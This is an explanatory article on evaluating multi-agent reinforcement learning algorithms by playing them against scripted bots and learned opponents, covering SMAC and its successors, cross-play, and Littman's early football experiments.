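# Evaluating multi-agent reinforcement learning by playing learned algorithms against each other

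## What is being tested when two learning algorithms play each other?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Many of the field's standard problems are team games, in which one group of agents has to beat another. To compare learning methods on these games, researchers have mostly used an opponent that follows rules written by people. Head-to-head evaluation replaces this opponent with a second learned team, which changes what the score measures because of the mathematics of the game.

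### Three marines against three marines

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy, which is now usually a neural network. The learning algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. An episode is one game played from start to finish.

The example throughout is 3m, a small battle from the computer game StarCraft II in which three marines fight three marines. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) made such battles a widely used benchmark, with a separate agent controlling each unit. A marine can see other units up to a distance of nine and shoot up to a distance of six. It cannot tell a teammate beyond its sight range from a dead one. According to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game*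 (Leroy, Pisane and Ernst, 2022), a marine has 45 hit points, loses 6 with each hit, and chooses among eight actions (do nothing, move in one of four directions, or attack one of three opponents).

Those numbers show why the marines must cooperate. Killing a marine takes eight hits. If all three shoot at the same target, it dies in the third volley and the enemy's fire drops by a third. If each picks a different target, no enemy dies until the eighth volley. Always shooting at the same target wastes a shot, though, because after two volleys it has 9 hit points left and two shots would finish it. The best team would fire the third shot at another target, which requires each marine to anticipate what the other two will do.

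A single central network could control all three marines, but it would face 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 joint actions, a number that grows exponentially with the size of the team, and it would need information that no marine has during the battle. Training, however, happens in a simulator, where the algorithm can look at the whole map. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm can use all the available information while it learns, but each finished policy acts only on what its own marine has seen and done. Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that the idea has no formal definition, and classes as centralised any information that the agents will lack when they act.

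### The main algorithms

The algorithms in these contests fall into two families. Value-based methods estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring and pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy-based methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, usually with the help of a critic, an extra network that estimates future reward and is used only during training.

For the value-based family the difficulty is to turn one estimate for the team into separate estimates for its members. VDN, the simplest solution in Amato's account, adds them up:

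Q(team) ≈ Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃

Each marine can then maximise its own term, and the three choices together maximise the sum. Most later value-based methods are attempts to combine the terms less restrictively while keeping this property, called the Individual-Global-Max condition.

| Algorithm | Family | How it trains a team |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | value-based | Each agent learns its own values and ignores the fact that its teammates are learning |
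| VDN | value-based | The team's value is the sum of the agents' values |
| QMIX | value-based | The team's value is a function that never falls when one agent's value rises; its weights depend on the full state |
| QTRAN | value-based | The sum may differ from the team's true value, and a separate term makes up the difference |
| QPLEX | value-based | Separates the worth of a situation from the advantage of each action, which lets it represent any team value that meets the condition |
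| COMA | policy-based | A central critic compares each agent's action with the alternatives open to that agent |
| DOP | policy-based | The critic breaks down into parts, one per agent |
| FOP | policy-based | Splits the best joint policy, under an objective that also rewards randomness, into one policy per agent |
| MAPPO | policy-based | Applies PPO, a popular single-agent algorithm, with a critic that sees the full state |

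The families overlap somewhat. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) built DOP by adding value decomposition to a policy-based method in *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients*, and *FOP* belongs to the same line of work. MAPPO adds the fewest new components. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that PPO with minimal tuning was competitive on four cooperative benchmarks.

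### From a contest to a cooperative problem

Most of these methods come from work on cooperation, but here they are tested in a battle. The reason goes back to 1994, when Littman argued in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the usual theory allows for only one adaptive agent and treats any others as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. A Markov game allows more than one agent to adapt.

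The version for two teams works as follows. The game is in some state s, which for 3m means the position and hit points of all six marines. Every agent acts at once. Write u₁ for the actions of team 1 taken together and u₂ for those of team 2. The game then moves to a new state s′ with probability

P(s′ | s, u₁, u₂)

and pays the teams rewards r₁ and r₂. No agent sees s itself. Each has its own observations, and its policy assigns a probability to every action given the history of what that agent has observed and done. If π₁ and π₂ stand for the two teams' policies, the value of the game to team 1 is

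J₁(π₁, π₂) = E[ r₁(0) + γ r₁(1) + γ² r₁(2) + … ]

where r₁(t) is the reward at timestep t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Team 1 wants the π₁ that makes J₁ largest. Which π₁ that is depends on π₂, so "the best policy" has no meaning until somebody specifies the opponent.

Suppose that somebody does, and π₂ never changes. In each state the opposing marines now choose u₂ with a fixed probability, and one can average over their choices:

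P̄(s′ | s, u₁) = Σ π₂(u₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, u₁, u₂), summed over all u₂

The opponent no longer appears on the left-hand side. (If the opposing policy uses memory, the state has to include that memory, and the same sum still applies.) The reward can be averaged in the same way. This leaves three agents with partial views, one shared reward and an environment with fixed probabilities, which is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a purely cooperative problem. Leroy and colleagues state that constraining one team to a stationary policy turns the two-team game into a Dec-POMDP for the other.

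A battle against a scripted bot counts as a test of cooperation because the enemy marines are part of the environment for the team that learns. Samvelyan and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the evaluator of a cooperative problem doesn't have to choose opponents. Here, whoever wrote the bot has already made that choice. The problem can still be very hard. Amato notes that the worst-case complexity of solving a Dec-POMDP optimally is essentially doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

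### Win rate, return, self-play and cross-play

The most common score is the win rate, the share of test episodes that a side wins. Its meaning depends on the rules for unfinished battles. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat for the learned team. In Leroy and colleagues' two-sided version, the team with more hit points left wins, and equal totals are a draw. Because draws are possible, when one side wins 40% of battles, the other may have won less than 60%.

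The return is the sum of the rewards that a side collects in an episode, and it can track winning closely. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a game for teams of five in which the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so a team's expected reward equals its win rate minus its loss rate. In 3m the marines usually also earn rewards for damage and kills. These make learning easier, but the return then tracks winning less closely, because two teams that trade shots can both collect a good return even though only one of them can win.

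Self-play means training a policy against itself or its earlier versions. Cross-play means matches between policies from separate training runs. In a table with the runs listed along both sides, self-play scores lie on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) uses such a table for cooperative tasks, where the two policies are partners. When the policies are opponents, the diagonal scores are not very informative, because in a symmetric game a policy beats itself exactly as often as it loses to itself. In one training set-up in *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), the self-play win rate stayed near 50% while the win rate against an opponent not used in training fell to 21.6%.

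### A policy is one draw from an algorithm

"QMIX beat VDN" can mean two things. It can mean that one network trained by QMIX beat one network trained by VDN, or that QMIX tends to produce networks that beat VDN's. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, make the difference precise by writing a training algorithm as a function with a random input:

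π = M(G, Θ, ω)

G is the game, Θ is the settings of the algorithm, and ω is the random seed that fixes the starting network and the chance events of training. Changing only ω produces a different policy, which sometimes plays very differently. In a negotiation game, for instance, separate runs may settle on different conventions for making offers. A claim about two algorithms is therefore about an average over pairs of seeds, and a match between two networks samples only one pair.

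If the QMIX network wins 700 games out of 1,000, the result gives a fairly precise estimate of how strong it is against its opponent. A million more games would make that estimate more precise but would not show how a second pair of training runs would turn out. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) therefore treats variation between training runs and variation between episodes of one fixed policy as separate quantities.

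Results can vary widely between runs of the same algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated single-agent running task into two groups of five. The runs differed only in their seeds, yet the group averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016). A comparison of two methods could therefore show a significant difference that came only from the seeds. Teams vary too. Leroy and colleagues trained groups of five teams side by side with one method and found the five so unequal that they advise selecting among them afterwards. Selection is sensible for anyone who wants a strong team, but the selected team's score then describes the best of five policies rather than the method's typical result.

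Training runs are expensive, so researchers do few of them. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) reports that work on the StarCraft benchmark usually uses about five, and argues for ten. Hawili and colleagues' tournament runs each entrant's training script once, so its 95% intervals show only how much a rating might change if the same networks played new games. The tournament therefore ranks trained networks, and it would take more training runs to find out whether the method behind the top entry would finish first again.

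### Five ways to choose the opponent

The opponent that requires the fewest resources is a scripted bot. The algorithm trains against the same bot that its finished policy faces in the test, so the win rate measures how well the algorithm finds a coordinated strategy against one known opponent.

Researchers can instead train policies separately, freeze them so they stop learning, and then play them against each other. Leroy and colleagues had each of 210 trained teams play every other team 20 times. In Hawili and colleagues' tournament, each pair of entrants plays 200 games. These matches measure the policies' relative strength, including how well each handles play it may never have encountered in training.

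In paired mode, two algorithms train against each other and both keep updating. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the StarCraft II Battle Arena for such contests. The score measures how well one algorithm adapts to another that is adapting to it, and it applies only to that pair. This is the only one of the five designs in which the averaging argument fails during learning, because each update to π₂ also changes P̄.

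Mixed mode, which the same platform offers, trains one algorithm against a pool of frozen learned policies, drawing one at random for each episode. This is harder than facing a single bot, but the environment is still fixed if the state includes which opponent was drawn, which the marines cannot observe directly. *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) notes that a single player likewise faces an ordinary one-player optimisation problem when its opponents' policies and their probabilities stay fixed. Mixed mode measures whether an algorithm can find one policy that does well on average against a given set of opponents.

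The last design reverses the roles by freezing the candidate and training a challenger solely to beat it. This measures how badly the candidate can lose. The ideal challenger is the best response, which *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) defines as the optimal policy against a frozen opponent. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) points out that how much a best response gains can be calculated exactly only in small discrete games. In other games, researchers have to use a learned approximation, so if the challenger fails, the candidate may be strong or the challenger may have trained badly.

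Littman's experiments on a two-player football game, played on a four-by-five grid, already showed how much the choice matters. Littman trained two policies with Q-learning, the ordinary value-based method, and two with minimax-Q, a variant that optimises against the worst possible opponent. For each algorithm, one policy trained against random moves and the other against a second learner using the same algorithm. The figures are the percentages of completed games that each policy won.

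| Policy | Against random moves | Against a hand-built bot | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random moves | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random moves | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The four policies do about equally well against an opponent that moves at random. One of the Q-learning policies does clearly best against the hand-built bot, winning 76.3% of its games, but wins none against the trained challengers. Q-learning looks for deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence, which a challenger can find. The policy's success against the hand-built bot was largely luck. Littman found that it had hit on a defence that happened to be perfect against that particular bot,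 and judged that a slightly different bot would have reversed the order of the two Q-learning policies.

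## What does a high win rate against a built-in bot show?

Littman's hand-built football bot appeared in one paper, but the scripted enemy in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) has appeared in hundreds. Much of what researchers believed about QMIX, MAPPO and their rivals came from battles against that enemy. It does surprisingly little, which limits how much those battles proved.

### SMAC and its scores

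Before 2019, most papers on cooperative multi-agent learning used small problems of their own. Samvelyan and colleagues complained that some were too simple and others suited the proposed algorithm, which made progress hard to measure. They released a fixed list of 14 battles in StarCraft II, together with PyMARL, a free code library with several algorithms already in it. Anyone with a new method could add it to the library and run it on the same maps as everyone else. By 2022 the benchmark had more than 600 citations, according to *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a successor.

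Many map names list the units. In 3s_vs_5z, for example, three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five zealots, which have to get close to attack. Some maps give both sides the same army, and others give the enemy extra units. A few require a particular tactic. In 3s_vs_5z, the stalkers have to kite, which means shooting, backing away and shooting again so that the zealots rarely reach them. In corridor, six zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 zerglings cannot surround them. The software also includes older maps such as 3m.

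*SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) describes a training reward of one point for each hit point removed, 10 for each kill and 200 for the win, rescaled so that destroying the whole enemy team earns about 20. In 3m, the rewards before rescaling are 135 points for damage, 30 for kills and 200 for winning, so the win is worth about 11 of the 20 rescaled points.

Ellis and colleagues noted in 2022 that win rates were near-perfect on most of the maps. *MAGIC* (2026), which introduces an algorithm of the same name, reports more recent figures, each averaged over five training runs.

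| Map | Learned team | Scripted enemy | QMIX | MAPPO | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | the same | 92.4% | 94.1% | 97.8% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 marines | 6 marines | 78.5% | 90.5% | 95.6% |
| MMM2 | 1 medivac, 2 marauders, 7 marines | 1 medivac, 3 marauders, 8 marines | 74.2% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 hydralisks | 8 zealots | 58.6% | 71.2% | 85.2% |
| corridor | 6 zealots | 24 zerglings | 48.2% | 54.8% | 83.4% |

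On SMAC maps like 3s5z, win rates are already so high that they barely distinguish a good algorithm from a better one, but they still differ on the hardest maps. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) reports average win rates across six hard maps of 73.4% for its own method and 43.9% for QMIX. The common claim that SMAC is solved is therefore true of most maps, but not of every algorithm on every map.

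### One order for the whole battle

Samvelyan and colleagues describe the enemy as the game's built-in AI, following carefully handcrafted rules. The default setting is "very difficult", which suggests an opponent that plans. Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SMAC-Hard*, trace its behaviour to a short script inside each map file, which anyone can read with the official StarCraft II editor. A battle goes like this:

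1. At the start, the script orders every enemy unit to attack towards the point where the learned team begins.
2. The units walk there. When one of them sees a member of the learned team, it attacks.
3. Each unit picks its target by the game's automatic rule, which favours the nearest unit in sight but also depends on a "hate value". A unit that is shooting attracts more of it, so the targets keep changing.
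4. An enemy with nobody in sight carries on to its destination and stays there.

The units receive no other order. They don't agree on a target, retreat when badly hurt or wait for one another.

Michalski and colleagues reached the same conclusion by experiment. While rebuilding SMAC without the commercial game, they noticed that the enemy's behaviour looked too simple for a "very difficult" AI. On three maps (MMM2, corridor and 2c_vs_64zg, where two colossi face 64 zerglings), they had a team choose random actions with a fixed random seed and switched the AI through its difficulty levels. The enemy behaved identically every time, and the rewards matched to at least the tenth decimal place. They then removed the built-in player, leaving nobody in control of the enemy units, and the results were still the same. They concluded that the built-in AI almost certainly never gives the units an order.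 In their own version, the enemy gets one command at the start and follows it until the battle ends.

A learning algorithm can exploit weaknesses in a built-in bot without anyone noticing. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the enemy has one extra zealot, Deng and colleagues saw enemy zealots get stuck after reaching the learned team's empty starting point. Many algorithms win this map by hiding until that happens and then killing the enemies one at a time. On 2m_vs_1z, two marines face a single zealot that turns towards whichever marine is shooting, so the marines take turns shooting to keep it changing direction. Both tricks win battles, and the win rate doesn't distinguish them from skills that would work against a more capable opponent.

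### Winning almost blind

The original maps have another weakness, which is that every battle begins the same way. The units and their positions are fixed, and the enemy always gets the same order. If the rest of the game were also free of chance, the state after each step would follow from the actions taken so far:

s₁ = f(s₀, u₀), s₂ = f(s₁, u₁), s₃ = f(s₂, u₂), …

The team could then find one winning sequence of actions and repeat it in every game. Each marine's policy would need only the marine's ID and the current timestep as input.

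Ellis and colleagues tested how close SMAC comes to this. They trained versions of MAPPO and QMIX whose agents received only the time step and their own identity, with no information about enemies or teammates. The algorithms could still use the full state during training, as usual. These blind policies did worse overall than normal ones, but on four maps, including 3s5z, the blind version of MAPPO was indistinguishable from the normal version. On 27m_vs_30m the gap was large, yet the blind policy still won often. QMIX's blind version did well on some maps where MAPPO's failed, such as 2c_vs_64zg. Both blind versions failed on only four maps: 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

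In a separate check, Ellis and colleagues tried to predict the value estimates of normal, fully trained QMIX networks from the time step alone. The typical error was only 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode, and it peaked at about 15%.

On much of SMAC, a high win rate is not evidence that the agents react to their opponents, because a team that cannot see its opponents can also achieve one. This does not prove that ordinary policies ignore what they see.

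SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' replacement, randomly draws the unit types and starting positions for each battle. The enemy starts either as a mirror image of the learned team or surrounding it. The blind policy learned nothing useful on any of the new maps. Scores also fell for ordinary algorithms, and they remain lower. On the new map with five Protoss units a side, *MAGIC* reports 36.8% for QMIX, 47.5% for MAPPO and 66.5% for its own method.

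The enemy in SMACv2 still fights by the same rule as before, so an algorithm can still specialise in beating that rule. *MARPO* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) lists non-stationary opponents among the benchmark's difficulties, but only the enemy's units and their positions change from battle to battle.

### Changing the script

Deng and colleagues first replaced the built-in bot's rule in 10m_vs_11m, where ten marines face eleven, with two simple ones. One enemy always shot at the nearest marine, and the other always shot at the weakest. QMIX and MAPPO each learned to beat either enemy almost every time within two million steps. When the enemy picked one of the two rules at random, QMIX won 36.88% of games and MAPPO won 39.38%.

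Replays showed why the win rate fell. A badly hurt marine should step back if the enemy shoots at whoever is nearest, but step forward and draw fire while the others attack if it shoots at whoever is weakest. The marines have to infer the rule from where the shots go, and they lose time and hit points doing so. Some of the fall may therefore be unavoidable, but Deng and colleagues don't say what the best possible team would score against the mixture, so we can't tell how much.

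The full benchmark, SMAC-HARD, does this across 23 maps. A language model planned strategies for both sides and wrote them as scripts, and another module critiqued the results. Deng and colleagues kept a script once the two sides' win rates had settled. The software picks among the scripts at random, with equal probabilities by default. It also lets a learning algorithm control the enemy.

In one test, the algorithms trained and played against the mixed scripts. In the other, they trained for ten million steps against the default enemy and played against the mixed scripts only afterwards. The table shows win rates on seven maps, rounded to whole percentages.

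| Map | Algorithm | Default enemy, 2m steps | Mixed scripts, 2m steps | Mixed scripts, 10m steps | Trained on default, tested on mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | QMIX | 98 | 99 | 99 | 1 |
| 3m | MAPPO | 99 | 62 | 100 | 10 |
| 10m_vs_11m | QMIX | 95 | 36 | 68 | 0 |
| 10m_vs_11m | MAPPO | 69 | 38 | 57 | 0 |
| 25m | QMIX | 98 | 53 | 78 | 0 |
| 25m | MAPPO | 97 | 26 | 46 | 0 |
| MMM | QMIX | 98 | 82 | 99 | 0 |
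| MMM | MAPPO | 93 | 25 | 33 | 0 |
| 2m_vs_1z | QMIX | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2m_vs_1z | MAPPO | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | QMIX | 99 | 88 | 99 | 34 |
| 3s_vs_3z | MAPPO | 98 | 100 | 99 | 41 |
| 3s_vs_5z | QMIX | 78 | 21 | 34 | 53 |
| 3s_vs_5z | MAPPO | 97 | 75 | 94 | 54 |

The most telling results in the table are for 3m, where QMIX beats the new scripts 99% of the time after training against them, but 1% of the time after training only against the default enemy. On MMM, the figures are 99% and zero. The new scripts are therefore not hard to beat on these maps, and the teams trained against the default enemy mostly learned how to beat that particular opponent.

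The zeros in the last column for 2m_vs_1z are weak evidence about transfer, because even the five algorithms that Deng and colleagues trained on the new scripts never won there. The zealot in SMAC-HARD stays on one marine, so taking turns no longer works. That marine has to keep running without a mistake while the other shoots.

All four algorithms in the transfer test scored zero on the same 12 of the 23 maps. The kiting maps are the main exception. QMIX's teams won 34% of games on 3s_vs_3z, 75% on 3s_vs_4z and 53% on 3s_vs_5z. Deng and colleagues suggest that three stalkers can beat three default zealots just by attacking, but that extra zealots force them to learn kiting, which works against almost any zealot. HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO whose agents need not share one network, doesn't fit this pattern, as it won 37% on the easiest of the three maps and nothing on the other two.

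On 3s_vs_5z, QMIX teams that had never met the new scripts beat them more often (53%) than QMIX teams that had trained against them for ten million steps (34%). This is probably because QMIX learned kiting more easily against the predictable enemy. If so, a varied set of opponents is better for testing teams but not necessarily for training them.

Some of the collapse in the transfer test could come from small differences in the game. Deng and colleagues had to convert the maps to two-player versions and switch off the default attack order, and they report no run with the old behaviour on the new maps. Such differences can matter a good deal. When Michalski and colleagues moved a VDN team from SMAClite to the original SMAC, its average return on 3s5z fell from 20 to 9, although the enemy had the same order in both.

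More recent work makes it unlikely that this explains everything. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) changed the enemy's strategy in SMAX, a simplified simulator of the same kind of battle. MAPPO and QMIX again collapsed from near-perfect scores. Training against several strategies and starting distances helped only partly. Both algorithms then won about 60% of battles under the conditions they had trained on and about 20% under new ones. Adding a network that estimates the current conditions from the battle so far narrowed the gap only slightly.

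### Scores on SMAC-HARD since 2024

Wu and colleagues give the most complete later figures. They trained seven algorithms for ten million steps on six of the maps and averaged the win rates over the last two million steps. MARPO is their own method, and MAT is built on a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

| Map | QMIX | MAPPO | HAPPO | QPLEX | MAT | MARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
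| 3m | 99.8 | 99.2 | 37.3 | 5.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 3s5z | 34.9 | 71.0 | 68.1 | 26.4 | 79.7 | 87.2 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 61.4 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 10.3 | 94.8 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 75.8 | 97.8 | 14.4 | 78.8 | 94.4 | 97.0 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 65.2 | 53.0 | 57.6 | 0.4 | 43.2 | 74.3 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 69.7 | 97.3 | 73.3 | 35.1 | 79.7 | 97.4 |

MARPO wins at least 94% on four of these maps, so win rates on parts of SMAC-HARD are already nearing the maximum. But the selection leaves out the maps where Deng and colleagues' algorithms did worst, including corridor, MMM2 and 2m_vs_1z. Jo and colleagues also tested their method against the mixed scripts on three maps and found that it outperformed every alternative they tried.

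Deng and colleagues report a 4.4% win rate for QPLEX on the 3m map, which suggests that the 5.7% figure is not a misprint. In their runs, QPLEX's win rate reached 99.6% after two million steps, then fell close to zero by ten million. They mention that the attention layers in some networks can break down late in training under the more variable returns, and QPLEX uses such layers. A win rate measured only at the end of training would not show that QPLEX had once solved the map.

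Scripts have also become more elaborate. *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 12 maps designed around classical Chinese stratagems, in which the enemy responds to the learned team, but only in ways its designers chose. In one map, a large enemy force attacks the team's base and turns back as soon as the team's zealots approach the enemy headquarters. The expected solution is to threaten the headquarters and defeat the returning units as they arrive in separate groups. *SLICR* (2026) adds frozen learned teams to SMAC-HARD's scripts and divides the opponents into those seen in training and those not seen.

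### The case for scripted bots

Most of these failures come from using a single script, but a benchmark can include several. Scripts also have advantages that learned opponents lack.

Built-in bots need almost no computing resources. A learned opponent requires training a second team, and a fair comparison requires training that team several times. With a scripted bot, the game itself uses most of the resources, and Michalski and colleagues reduced these too with SMAClite, which needs about 100 MB of memory compared with 600 MB for SMAC. They could rebuild the opponent from scratch because its whole behaviour fits into one command. The ranking of nine algorithms was largely the same in the rebuilt version as in the original.

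Built-in bots are repeatable. In the test that exposed the idle built-in AI, the same seed and actions also gave the same rewards to ten decimal places. When a result looks strange, researchers can replay the battle and read the rule the enemy was following. Deng and colleagues explained the zeros on 2m_vs_1z this way. The explanation would have been much harder to find if a neural network had controlled the zealot.

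Built-in bots also stay the same from one year to the next, so win rates from different papers can be compared if the rest of the set-up is the same too. Deng and colleagues' win rates for MAPPO on SMAC-HARD are within four percentage points of Wu and colleagues' on all six maps that both used. On the original corridor map, however, QMIX's win rate is 48.2% in *MAGIC* and zero in Deng and colleagues' results after two million steps. The difference must come from the training, since the enemy is identical.

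Samvelyan and colleagues point out that many practical problems, such as reducing traffic or managing a distributed system, have a single operator and no adversary. A scripted enemy is a reasonable stand-in for an environment with no opponent trying to outwit the agents. Researchers who want a tougher test can write a tougher bot, as Leroy and colleagues did.

If a team wins 95% of its games against the script on 5m_vs_6m, five marines that each act on their own view have learned to beat six that walk towards them and shoot by the game's targeting rule. They probably did not do it by replaying a fixed sequence of moves, because neither of Ellis and colleagues' blind algorithms could learn that map. The same win rate on 3s5z shows less, because a blind team can match it. A low win rate shows that an algorithm has failed at something basic, since the enemy follows a single order.

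The ranking of the algorithms can change with the enemy's script. On MMM2, HAPPO had the highest win rate of the five algorithms in Deng and colleagues' comparison, at 91% against the default enemy. Against the mixed scripts, with five times as much training, HAPPO won 4% of its games, and LDSA, a value-based method that assigns subtasks to agents, had the highest win rate at 53%.

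## Does the ranking change when the opponent has also learned?

New scripts changed the ranking of the algorithms in SMAC-HARD, and learned opponents can change it too. The ranking had already changed with the opponent in Littman's 1994 football study, where the policy that scored most often against a random player did worst against a hand-built one. Similar reversals occurred in later contests, but it is often hard to tell whether the ranking changed because the opponent had learned or because it was stronger.

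### Counting goals in Littman's football game

Each player in Littman's game can move one square north, south, east or west, or stand still. The game carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the player who was standing there. So a defender can stop an attack by standing where the attacker wants to go, and a clever one can do this forever if the attacker always makes the same choice.

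Ordinary Q-learning has no answer to this, because it values a position s by its single best action a:

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

Minimax-Q stores a value for every combination of its own action a and the opponent's action o. It then looks for the probabilities π(a) that give the best result if the opponent makes the most damaging reply:

V(s) = max over π of [ min over o of Σ π(a) · Q(s, a, o) ], summed over all a

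In rock, paper, scissors, this gives a probability of one third to each action, and no opponent can gain anything against it.

The win percentages of Littman's four policies leave out draws, which were common because every step had a 10% chance of ending the game. They also don't show how many games ended in a goal, which ranged from 1,200 to 14,300 per 100,000 steps depending on the players. Multiplying these counts by the percentages gives each policy's goal difference, rounded here to the nearest hundred.

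| Policy | Against random moves | Against the hand-built bot | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random moves | +6,400 | −200 | −1,300 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | +7,100 | +400 | −1,100 |
| Q-learning, trained against random moves | +11,200 | −6,800 | −5,500 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | +8,500 | +1,700 | −1,200 |

The four policies have nearly the same win percentage against the random player, but their goal differences vary more. The Q-learning policy trained against random moves has the best goal difference by a wide margin, since it had trained to beat that opponent, but it comes last in the other two columns.

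The last column also changes how the other Q-learning policy compares with the minimax-Q policies. It won none of its games against its challenger, while the minimax-Q policies won more than a third of theirs. But its challenger scored only 1,200 goals in 100,000 steps, so the policy had a good defence despite its useless attack. The better minimax-Q policy scored about 1,650 goals against its own challenger and conceded about 2,750, so its goal difference was almost the same. Which of the two policies is harder to beat depends on whether we count the share of games won or the margin.

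Testing policies against the challengers was an early version of what researchers now call an exploitability test. Each challenger was a Q-learner with limited training, so a stronger one might have exploited the policies more. Each row of the table also covers only one trained policy.

In the long run, the training opponent should not matter to minimax-Q, because the algorithm always optimizes against the opponent's worst reply. But the policy trained against another learner did slightly better in every column. Littman concluded that the algorithm had not finished learning after a million steps, and that a strong opponent leads a learner into the positions that matter.

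In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that other researchers objected to freezing the policies before the test. A player that keeps learning may not need to randomise, because it can change its policy once an opponent starts to exploit it. Littman accepted that separating learning from testing was awkward, but thought it reasonable to expect a learning algorithm to produce a policy that plays well without further learning. Most of the later contests also test frozen policies.

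### Predators, prey and armies of 64

Deep learning made it possible to hold such contests between teams. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG, a policy-based algorithm that gives each agent its own critic, so the agents can have opposing goals. During training, each critic receives every agent's observations and actions. The paper compared MADDPG with DDPG, in which each agent learns alone.

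In one game, three predators chase a faster prey around obstacles, and the score is the average number of times they touch it per episode. Lowe and colleagues tried every combination of the two algorithms for predators and prey.

| Speed of the prey | Predators | Touches of MADDPG prey | Touches of DDPG prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% faster | MADDPG | 11.0 | 16.1 |
| 30% faster | DDPG | 10.3 | 9.4 |
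| Twice as fast | MADDPG | 0.202 | 0.405 |
| Twice as fast | DDPG | 0.298 | 0.321 |

For the slower prey, the paper's text compares only two of these figures. MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times, and DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. Both the predators' and the prey's algorithms differ between these two pairings, so the comparison cannot show whether the predators or the prey made the difference.

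With one side held fixed, the ranking is less consistent and can depend on which algorithm trained the opponent. When the prey is twice as fast, MADDPG trains better predators against DDPG prey (0.405 to 0.321), but DDPG trains better predators against MADDPG prey (0.298 to 0.202). When the prey is only 30% faster, the ranking of the prey algorithms depends on the predators instead. MADDPG prey escapes MADDPG predators more often than DDPG prey does, but it escapes DDPG predators slightly less often. These figures come from three training runs and have no error margins, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

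Lowe and colleagues found a more stable ranking in a game of deception, for which they used ten training runs. Two agents try to reach a target without revealing to an adversary which of two landmarks it is. Whether the adversary was trained with MADDPG or DDPG, MADDPG agents reached the target in more than 92% of episodes and DDPG agents in less than 75%. MADDPG also produced the better adversary against both kinds of agent. The ranking can therefore stay the same against learned opponents if one algorithm is clearly better at the game.

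*Competitive Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that its algorithm, CoPG, won 80% of matches against MADDPG in a football game similar to Littman's. According to Amato, few people still use MADDPG, but its centralised critic is now common in other algorithms.

Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, moved to battles between armies of 64 agents on a grid. A value that depends on the actions of 64 agents is hard to learn, so they replaced the neighbours of agent j with an average:

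Q(s, a₁, a₂, …, a₆₄) ≈ Q(s, aⱼ, āⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the agent's own action and āⱼ is the mean action of its neighbours. Yang and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea, the value-based MF-Q and the policy-based MF-AC. The opponents were independent Q-learning (the IQL of the StarCraft contests) and an ordinary actor-critic, which are the same two methods without the averaging. MADDPG could not be used because its critic requires a fixed number of agents, and agents die in battle.

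Each algorithm trained for 2,000 rounds of self-play, and the trained armies then fought each other for 2,000 rounds. A kill earned 5 points and an attack on an enemy earned 0.2, with small penalties for moving, attacking an empty square or being hit. MF-Q won most often. Independent Q-learning came second, far ahead of both actor-critic methods, including the one that used the averaging. The order was the same in battles with 8, 144 and 256 agents.

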